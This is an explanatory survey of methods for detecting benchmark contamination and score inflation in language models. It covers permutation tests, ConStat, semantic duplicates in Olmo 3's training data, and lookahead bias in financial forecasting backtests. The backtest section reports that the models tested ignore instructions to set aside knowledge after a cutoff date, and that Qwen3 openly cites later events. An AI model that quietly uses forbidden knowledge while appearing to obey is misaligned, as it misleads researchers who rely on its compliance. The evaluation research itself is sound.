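Suppose the model never saw the test. The published order is then just one more random order, so in a ranking of all m + 1 versions by probability it is equally likely to take any place (leaving aside ties). The chance that it lands in the top r places is r/(m + 1). With b versions above it, the published order is in place b + 1, and the chance of ranking that high or higher is

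p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If two of 99 shuffles beat the published order, p is 3/100, or 0.03. An auditor who reports contamination only when p is 0.05 or less will wrongly flag an unexposed model at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds for any model and any number of shuffles, as long as the questions are exchangeable. The membership scores have no comparable guarantee, because their thresholds depend on finding suitable unseen text.

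With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.01, so very strong evidence requires many more. To get around this, Oren and colleagues also split the test questions into blocks of neighboring questions and shuffle within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version, then use a t-test to check whether the differences average above zero. For example, if the differences across 50 blocks average 2 with a standard deviation of 5, then t is 2/(5/√50) = 2.83 and p is about 0.003. The false-positive guarantee for this version is only approximate, and it requires the questions to be independent draws from the same source.

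To see how much exposure detection required, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. Block shuffling detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, the limit of reliable detection was around four copies.

They then applied the method to LLaMA 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two older models on eight public tests, and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With about thirty comparisons, one p-value that low is only borderline evidence.

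Exchangeability is hard to confirm for a published test. If its makers sorted the questions by topic or left duplicates next to each other, even a model that never saw the test may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM, which had trained only on biomedical papers, as a control. They left out 14 of MMLU's 57 test files because the method flagged either BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The method also misses copies with the questions in a different order, and it requires token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal.

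### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods try to judge a whole dataset, since weak evidence from each text can add up. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compared three of them on 25 models. LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores and tests whether they differ between the suspect texts and similar texts the model never saw. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has another model write the comparison texts. CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset before each text and checks whether this lowers the probability the model assigns to the text. An example normally helps a model predict unfamiliar material, so a drop suggests that the model had already seen the dataset.

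The three methods were right in only 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. In one set of trials, Zarzecki and colleagues gave them 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, about as many as a typical test contains. Half of the parts were in Pythia's training data and half were not. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12, and CoDeC in 16, because it flagged every part as seen. But LLM Dataset Inference had closely matched unseen texts for comparison in these trials. In others, where the unseen texts differed in style or content from the texts being tested, it raised false alarms.

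*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind CoDeC to models that return only text. The method compares next-token predictions with and without related examples in the prompt, and records whether the examples turn a right prediction wrong or a wrong one right. Only about 10% of positions change, so the method tests 16 promising positions per document, which keeps an audit of 100 documents to 3,200 requests. On 11 open models, it separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.961 for CoDeC, 0.759 for the zlib ratio, 0.599 for Min-K% and 0.585 for loss.

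CoDeC does much better here than in the trials by Zarzecki and colleagues, probably because the comparison was easier. The unseen datasets all dated from after the models' training cutoffs, so differences in date may again explain part of the separation, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge.

Their method did poorly on current commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but the datasets they had probably seen scored much like new ones from 2026. Lau and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability, since the examples can change few predictions when a model already predicts nearly every token correctly.

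Tests based on probability can also be unreliable for data used in reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and need not make the wording of the training questions more probable. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that these tests gave unstable results on such data. Its own method, which prompts the model to critique its first answer, was more stable.

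Reviews of the field are similarly discouraging. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* reviewed 50 papers, tested three common assumptions, and found that methods based on them could do about as badly as random guessing on pretraining data. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report that a 2026 review by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, covering 55 studies, found no method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

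### Why a negative result doesn't make an answer new

A test that finds nothing may have had little chance of finding anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for how many questions an auditor needs. Let α be the share of the questions that the model saw. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. To detect contamination 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor needs roughly

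number of questions ≈ (2.49 / (α · e))².

If the model saw 10% of the questions and e is 0.2, reliable detection requires about 15,500 questions. The test portion of GSM8K, the set of school word problems, has 1,319. With that many, the same score could reliably detect contamination only if the model had seen at least about a third of them.

The weakest membership scores do even worse. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC of 0.516 that Duan and colleagues found for loss corresponds to an e of about 0.06. The auditor would then need about 1,900 questions, even if the model had seen all of them. These figures are rough. In experiments by Shihab and colleagues, the formula was unreliable when the number of questions it gave was small.

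The form of the exposure also matters. Shihab and colleagues added questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, to a small model's training data in several forms. Exact copies left the clearest trace, and paraphrases left a weaker one. Text containing only the answers or explanations at first seemed to leave a trace too, but the same effect appeared in a matched model that had not been trained on such text. This is a serious gap for judging whether a claim is familiar, since the answer matters most.

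Even if a perfect test showed that a trivia question was not in the training data, the answer could still have appeared in other training documents. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting a negative result as a limit of the method and the tester's access, not as evidence that the training data was clean.

### Testing for an inflated score instead

Even a positive result does not show that seeing the questions improved a model's score. The Llemma models apparently saw GSM8K questions without gaining from them, and Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy of a test in the training data barely affected scores.

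Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, set exposure aside and test for inflation directly. They compare a model's score on a public test with its score on a similar reference test, and use about 20 other models to allow for differences in difficulty. First they find the model's percentile among the other models on the reference test. Then they look up the score at that percentile on the public test, which is the score they would expect from the model. The estimated inflation is

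δ = S − F⁻¹(F_ref(S_ref)),

where S and S_ref are the model's scores on the public and reference tests. F and F_ref convert scores on those tests into percentiles, and F⁻¹ converts a percentile back into a public-test score. In practice, Dekoninck and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the other models' pairs of scores. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test, and the curve predicts 37% on the public one. It actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. To get a p-value, they repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and of the comparison models.

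The reference test determines what kind of inflation the method can find. If the test rewords the public questions, a positive δ suggests that the model relies on their exact wording. If it uses new questions of the same kind, a positive δ suggests that the model learned the public ones in particular. If it is a different test of the same skill, δ may also reflect differences between the tests. Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its MathQA score, but only about six points higher than it did on GSM1k. MathQA is multiple choice, and the model had to answer without writing out its working, so much of the 39-point gap probably comes from the format.

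To check ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on half of each public test and took the gap between their scores on the two halves as the true inflation. With newly generated reference questions, ConStat detected 98% of the 61 contaminated models, and its estimates closely tracked the true inflation. The best exposure-based method detected 71%, even though its thresholds had been tuned on unseen questions that a real auditor wouldn't have.

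Results for Mistral 7B show that signs of exposure and signs of score inflation don't always appear together. On GSM8K, the question-order test found no sign of exposure (p = 0.507), but ConStat estimated that the score was 8 points too high (p = 0.0015). The model may have trained on reworded or reordered copies, or on many similar problems. On MMLU, the question-order test gave some evidence of exposure (p = 0.011, after the researchers removed the unsuitable files), while ConStat found no significant inflation (p = 0.15). Neither MMLU result is conclusive, but an auditor who ran only one of the two methods would have misjudged at least the GSM8K score.

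ConStat measures inflation only relative to other models. If every model gained ten points on a public test from having seen it, the fitted curve would be the same as if the test were ten points easier, and ConStat would detect no inflation. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that this is good enough for choosing between models, but a gain that all models share still makes each score too high as an estimate of how often a model will be right about claims that nobody has written down.

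## Reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3

Auditors rely on statistical tests because they usually can't see the training data. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most developers publish no figures on how much a model's training data overlaps with its tests. But the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), so anyone can search it for test items, including reworded ones.

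Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of test items. They call training on such duplicates soft contamination. They define a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a harder exercise that includes the test item counts, but one that covers only part of it generally doesn't. They also counted training items that supply the main insight behind a test problem, which is a looser standard.

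### Searching by meaning

The search covered four tests: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) and MuSR (murder mysteries in which the solver has to identify the culprit from a long story). Spiesberger and colleagues took a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data used to post-train its Instruct model, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model then converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. To compare two lists a and b, they used

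cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

Very similar items aren't always duplicates, so the researchers checked the closest matches. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they took the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets and selected 100 of them, either the closest or a random sample. They used Gemini 3 Flash to flag duplicates and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the flagged texts. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8.

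The researchers checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent. It did worse when the training item was a harder problem that included the test item, missing 30.4% of these pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, especially since they searched so little of the pretraining data. This is less certain for the share of problems with at least one duplicate, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of non-duplicates will make about five mistakes in every 100, enough to make almost any problem look duplicated. The second judge presumably caught some of these mistakes. The closest matches alone included duplicates for about 90% of MBPP problems, and the first judge never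 flagged an unrelated CodeForces pair in the validation sample. So the errors probably don't change the overall result.

One MBPP task reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." The function should turn [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The test's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, removes items from the end and reverses the result. Olmo 3's post-training data includes an exercise that asks for a function to collect all the integers from a nested list in order. Its solution goes through the list from the start and calls itself whenever it reaches another list. The two task descriptions share at most three consecutive words ("write a function"), and the programs work differently, but a model that learned the training exercise could solve the test task.

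### What the search found

| Test | Duplicates in the data searched |
|---|---|
| MBPP | At least one semantic duplicate for every problem |
| CodeForces | At least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of puzzles, and few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | None |

Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by type. The largest group, with 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, consisted of different problems that the same algorithm solves. Near-verbatim restatements and paraphrases in the same language made up about 25% of the CodeForces pairs and 22% of the MBPP pairs. The result for MBPP therefore doesn't mean that Olmo 3 had read a paraphrase of every question.

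For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If you replace each zero with 1 and each one with −1, the first problem becomes the second, and one standard method solves both. Most people would say that a student who had practiced the second problem had learned the method, not seen the answer to the first.

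The ZebraLogic copies are a clearer case of contamination. They were in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, although Ettinger and colleagues report scores on that test, an error they have since corrected. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so ordinary improvement could also explain the later gain. After training on about half the puzzles, the model still got two thirds of the full test wrong.

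### Why standard filters miss reworded items

Developers usually look for test items in their training data by matching sequences of words or characters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on another family of fully open models, describes a modified version of the Allen Institute's filter. This version cuts each test item into overlapping sequences of eight tokens and looks for them in the training documents. When it finds one, it extends the match as far as possible and scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare sequences. The models' developers removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher. They found contamination in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset, but acknowledge that the filter can't find paraphrased or translated test items.

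The list-flattening exercise would pass this filter because its description never matches eight tokens in a row. A filter for three-word matches would catch it, but also every other exercise containing "write a function".

Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
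| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4 (matching 50-character strings) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (matching 13-word sequences) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

This comparison slightly understates how well the filters work, because Ettinger and colleagues had already filtered their data and the search could find only the duplicates that remained. The figures therefore don't measure what share of all duplicates a filter removes from raw data, but they show that running more filters of the same kind would remove few more.

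*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) warns that translated test items can also evade text matching and still raise scores, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes the same argument about solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data. Synthetic data is a growing concern because developers now produce so much of it. K2-Horizon's developers, for example, generated about 10 trillion tokens for pretraining, partly by having models rewrite existing problems and solutions.

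Developers can check small datasets more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million possible pairs, by combining text matching with a judgment of meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues had about 350 million texts to consider for each test item, so they could have a model judge only a tiny fraction. They suggest that developers share a small model trained to recognize duplicates. In held-out samples, their prototypes found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates, with few false alarms.

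### Training on half of a test

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on exact copies or semantic duplicates of the questions in one half, the seen items, and then tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also gave it a related test to see whether any improvement carried over.

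The researchers had to create the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, they kept the logic behind each mystery and had a model write a new story around it. For MBPP, they had a model reword the tasks and write different solutions. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, reordered the clues or replaced categories such as colors with shapes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step reasoning for Olmo to learn from.

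| Test | Training items | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | Same logic, new story | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
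| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic | All three changes | 36.9% | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.1%, 50.4% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model had trained on exact copies or new stories. It can't have memorized answers to the unseen mysteries, so it must have learned something that helps with MuSR mysteries in general. Part of what it learned was probably Claude's way of working through them. In shorter training runs, Olmo reached about 86% with reasoning written by Claude, but only about 82% with reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini. Claude itself scores 91.6% on MuSR, and GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.0%.

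The results for the other tests are mixed. Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks helped mainly with those same tasks. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7.2 points, but each half has only about 210 tasks, so chance could account for much of the gain. Most kinds of ZebraLogic duplicate barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse. Olmo had also trained on copies of many supposedly unseen ZebraLogic puzzles before the experiment began.

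A common remedy for contamination is to drop the questions known to be in the training data and score the model on the rest. On MuSR, this would barely correct the score. After training on exact copies of half the questions, the model scored 87.3% on the other half, less than a point below its score on the half it had seen. The ConStat paper measured inflation as the difference between two such halves. By that measure, MuSR would show almost no inflation, even though training had added 21 points to the score.

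If the score still overstates the model's accuracy on the target claims, those claims must be harder for it than the unseen test questions. Someone who has only the test can't measure how much harder they are, because that depends on which questions the model will face later.

### A more realistic amount of exposure

Training only on duplicates is an extreme case, so the researchers also tried a smaller share. About 40% of the MBPP matches they sampled from the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates. This suggests that about four in every 10,000 training items (0.4 × 0.001) duplicate any given MBPP task.

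They applied this rate to MuSR, for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo's data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 seen mysteries, and trained three base models on this mixture for ten passes. For comparison, they trained the same models on the ordinary examples alone and on a mixture with 500 exact copies. The table gives accuracy on the 125 unseen mysteries.

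| Model | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates therefore added 10 to 11 points on mysteries the models had never seen. The result is weaker for Olmo than for the Qwen models. Olmo showed no benefit after five passes, and part of its later advantage arose because the model trained on ordinary data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

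The two Qwen models trained on exact copies got 99% to 100% of the seen mysteries right, far above their scores on the unseen ones. Comparing the two halves would easily expose this kind of memorization. After training on semantic duplicates, the Qwen models' scores on the two halves differed by only three to five points.

The amount of exposure is only partly realistic. The rate comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises resemble many others. For CodeForces, the researchers found only a few duplicates per problem. Because they duplicated every seen mystery at the same time, 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries, which is unlikely in any general-purpose dataset. The experiment shows that a few duplicates per question can matter, but the 10-point figure shouldn't be used to correct other scores.

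### Is this just ordinary learning?

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to the rest of a test but not to related tests. The gain on MuSR seems to fit, since accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, stayed flat. But Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show. In the more realistic experiment, Qwen3 improved modestly on TrueDetective. The related test for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, which asks school science questions, and there was little reason to expect logic puzzles to help with those.

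The MBPP results, however, suggest that gains can carry over to another test. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems, Olmo's accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of Python tasks, rose by 11.7 points. HumanEval was the only related test on which the model clearly had relevant skill before this training, so the evidence that gains stay within one test is fairly weak.

The experiments also don't show that a model needs duplicates to improve. In one control, the researchers trained Olmo on the texts most similar to MuSR that weren't duplicates, and accuracy barely changed. But Olmo's data contained nothing like MuSR, so even the most similar texts had little to do with murder mysteries. For the unseen half, the duplicates of the seen half were just other mysteries of the same type, so newly written mysteries might have helped as much.

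The most serious objection is that education exists to teach people to solve problems by practicing similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training. I think the objection holds for someone who wants help with common tasks. If you need a function to flatten a list, it doesn't matter that the model has seen a hundred versions of the exercise. But the score is misleading when people treat it as a measure of reasoning on new kinds of problems.

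Nobody has tested how much soft contamination affects the strongest models. Spiesberger and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in their first experiments they trained only small sets of added weights. A stronger model may already be able to solve such problems, so duplicates would add little. But the largest developers train on more text and more synthetic data, which probably contain more duplicates.

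### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for a type of test without using any of the test's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task". Examples include adding question-and-answer exercises to pretraining data and choosing the data mixture that gives the best test scores. The paper considers this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but shows that it can distort comparisons between models.

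They compared 56 base models on the multiple-choice test MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. To allow for differences in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), they fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the compute used in pretraining, and c is the level of log C below which models only guess. The slope α is how fast accuracy rises with log C above c. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

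The researchers then gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more, and the advantage of the newer ones disappeared. When only older models were given this training, they gained a similar advantage over older models that had not received it. Most of the apparent progress at equal compute therefore seems to have come from practice on these kinds of tasks.

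Memorized test answers could also have given newer models an advantage, so the researchers varied the format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a commonsense test, newer models had no significant advantage when the score depended on which answer they assigned the highest probability as a continuation. They had a large advantage when the researchers presented the same questions with labelled options, as in MMLU. On MMLU itself, removing the labelled options eliminated the advantage. Newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without necessarily gaining knowledge. Memorization could still contribute if it depends on the format, since most of the MMLU copies that researchers have found online include the options.

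Olmo 3's training data includes material written with tests in mind. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar ones. In a trial that mixed this material equally with web text, accuracy rose by 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K. An older collection, whose makers had judged it by GSM8K scores, raised GSM8K by 38.2 points and MATH by 10.4. Training data aimed at one test can therefore improve scores on another, but the size of the gain varies considerably.

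Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in high-altitude Mexico City, after which the organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. Equal practice makes the ranking fairer, but suitable training material may be expensive or unavailable. It also leaves every model well prepared for the test, so the scores don't measure how accurate the models would be on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

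## Forecasts of stock returns and investment for past dates

Checking a real forecast means waiting for the outcome, so researchers often test models on past dates. For example, they show a model a headline from 2015, ask how the stock will move next, and look up how it moved. Investors and economists call this a backtest.

The return is easy to look up because it's on the public record, so the training data of a model trained in 2023 may well include text about it. The model may then forecast returns for 2015 more accurately than returns for next year. Lookahead bias is the inflation of a forecast's accuracy by training on text about the outcome. Economists avoid it in ordinary statistical models by fitting the model only to data up to each date before forecasting the next one. Doing the same with a large language model would mean training a new one for every date.

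### How well models remember economic figures

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for economic figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. This is a recall query, like the half-finished mathematics problems that researchers gave to Qwen2.5. The table compares the model's average error for dates before its October 2023 cutoff with its average error for dates from then until February 2025.

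| Figure | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Change in US payrolls | 0.00% (last ten years) | 97.4% |

The unemployment error stayed small after the cutoff partly because the rate changes slowly, so an old figure is a decent guess. Payroll changes vary widely from month to month, and the model's estimates of them were perfect before the cutoff and useless after it.

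Researchers often try to prevent recall by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore information from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%, which it does about half the time. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters before the pretend cutoff and 98.0% of those between it and the real cutoff. After the real cutoff, accuracy was 40%, but that period contains only about five quarters, so the figure probably reflects two right answers and is a poor estimate of the model's forecasting skill. The 98% is better evidence that the model was still recalling outcomes, because no forecaster who didn't know them could expect to do that well.

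Another common remedy is masking, which removes names, dates and numbers from a text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening remarks from companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It succeeded for every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also recognized a 2018 call from the furniture company Ethan Allen, including the quarter. The masked text still contained clues, including mentions of design centers, a retail division and a recent change in tax law.

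If a model obeys the instruction to ignore everything after 2010 and forecasts 2015 correctly, it may have worked out the answer or remembered it. If the forecast is wrong, the model may lack skill or be imitating the mistaken forecasts that people made at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no set of such answers can reveal what the same model would have forecast if its training had ended in 2010.

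Knowledge of later events can affect a model's answer even if the model doesn't remember the particular outcome. In one of their examples, a model classifies the tone of a 2007 article about the housing market. A reader in 2007 might have called the article optimistic, but a model that has read about the 2008 crash may call it negative, even though the article contains no later information. Tasks such as extracting a company's name are mostly safe from this problem, because knowing what happened later wouldn't change the answer.

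Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, are more optimistic that economists can manage this kind of leakage by choosing models and research designs carefully.

### Pretending that 2005 is 2030

Changing only the date in a prompt can show whether a model follows an instruction to ignore later events. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, gave models a few statistics about the American economy and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt set the date as May 15, 2005, with an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. A second prompt gave the same figures but set the date as February 15, 2030. Both included an instruction not to use any knowledge from after May 2002 except those figures. A model that followed the instruction should give the same forecasts for both dates.

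Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this test with statistics from 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025. For each prompt, they collected 100 forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth from Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models' forecasts differed significantly between the real and fake dates for all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The differences were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. With figures from November 2008, every model forecast lower numbers under the real date than under the fake one.

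A model can fail this test without using the outcome. By November 2008 people already knew that a financial crisis was under way, and a model that draws on this has broken the instruction without using later information. But its score would still be misleading, because the model knows much more about the background to 2008 than it will know about the background to a date after its training. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. They also ran a version in which the forbidden period began on the forecast date itself, and all three models failed that too. In this version Qwen3 openly used later events at least once, when it was given figures from August 2008 and based its inflation forecast on the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

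The models might also simply react to dates. When Eliseev and Seleznev compared different future dates, the forecasts varied somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the season. In most cases, though, these differences were much smaller than those between real and fake dates.

### Asking about a company and a date

The fake date test shows that something is wrong with a backtest but doesn't connect it to what the model remembers about each case. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test that does. They give a model a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, ask whether the stock went up or down that day, and tell it to answer "unknown" if it doesn't recall. They then read off the probability of each answer and compute

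R = P(up) + P(down).

If R is near 1, the model is committing itself to an answer, and if R is near 0 it is declining to give one. (Gao and colleagues call this quantity Lookahead Propensity.)

Kodak is their most striking example. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its stock rose by as much as 318%. When Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B only Kodak's name, its symbol and the date of the jump, the model's P(up) was about 0.9999. So if this model correctly judges the loan headline to be good for the stock, that is little evidence of forecasting skill.

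The main data set has 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. R averaged 0.41 and was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases. In 42% of cases, the model put nearly all the probability on "unknown". For dates in 2024, after the model's December 2023 cutoff, R was always below 0.0001.

A model with a high R is likely to answer, but its answer may be wrong. Gao and colleagues checked accuracy by comparing P(up) − P(down) with the actual returns. Moving from "unknown" to a certain "up" was associated with a return only 0.26 percentage points higher. Half of the daily returns in the sample were gains or losses of more than about 1%, so the difference would have been much larger if the model reliably remembered the direction. Memories as accurate as the one of Kodak must therefore be rare.

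To find out whether memory affects the forecasts, Gao and colleagues had the same model classify each headline as good, neutral or bad for the stock. Call this signal S, with values of 1, 0 and −1. They then fitted

next-day return = firm effect + date effect + φS + ηR + δ(S × R) + error.

The firm and date effects remove average differences between companies and between days. The coefficient φ is the signal's effect when recall is zero, and η allows for returns that are higher or lower on days with high recall. The most important coefficient is the interaction δ, which measures how much better the signal predicts returns when the model's answers also indicate recall of the outcome.

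The estimates are φ = 0.141 and δ = 0.162, in percentage points. A headline that the model calls good rather than neutral therefore goes with a return 0.141 points higher when R is 0, and 0.303 points higher when R is 1. The standard deviation of R is 0.415, so one standard deviation more recall adds 0.162 × 0.415 = 0.067 points to this difference. That is 32% of the signal's effect when the regression leaves recall out, which is 0.209 points.

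They repeated the exercise with 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020, using the transcripts to predict each company's capital investment two quarters later. Here a one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised the signal's effect by 12%.

These percentages do not measure the share of the forecasts' success that comes from memory, although the two are about equal for stock returns. At the average R of 0.414, the interaction contributes 0.067 points, or roughly a third of the signal's effect. For investment, R averages only 0.028, so the interaction contributes 0.512 × 0.028 = 0.014 out of 0.547, which is less than 3%. Memory matters a lot for the companies whose investment the model recalls, but there are too few of them to affect the overall result much.

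After the cutoff, the interaction was no longer statistically significant in either exercise, but the signal still predicted both returns and investment. Its effect on returns in 2024 was 0.436 points, about twice the 0.209 from before the cutoff. If the loss of memory had been the only change, the effect should have dropped to around 0.141, so something else about 2024 must have made headlines more informative. For investment, the effect fell from 0.547 to 0.230, but companies in the later sample invested less and the regression was slightly different. Comparing the two periods therefore can't measure how much memory inflated the earlier effects, though it does show that the forecasts didn't rely on memory alone.

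### What the test assumes

Gao and colleagues derive the test from a simple model of contamination. The return is m + e, where m is what one could expect from the headline and e is the surprise. A contaminated forecast is m + γRe, where γ is the degree to which the model lets its memory into the forecast. Write x for γR and V for the variance of e divided by the variance of m. The slope from regressing returns on forecasts, for cases with the same R, is then

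slope = (1 + Vx) / (1 + Vx²).

Without contamination, γ is 0, so the slope is 1 for every value of R and δ is 0. With a little contamination, the slope rises with R, which makes δ positive.

However, the slope falls again when contamination is high, because the forecast approaches the outcome itself. Daily returns are nearly all surprise, so suppose that V is 100. The slope then rises to about 5.5 at x = 0.09 and falls to 2 at x = 0.5 and 1 at x = 1. A model that relied heavily on its memory could therefore pass the test. Gao and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the slope never falls as R rises. Researchers can check this assumption by estimating the slope separately for low, medium and high R.

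They also assume that R is unrelated to the surprise, including its size. This is harder to accept, since Kodak's jump got so much coverage because it was so large. R was also highest in 2020, when it averaged about 0.88 and markets were unusually volatile. The signal has only three values, so "good" will coincide with bigger gains when prices move more, and that would make δ positive even if the model had memorized nothing.

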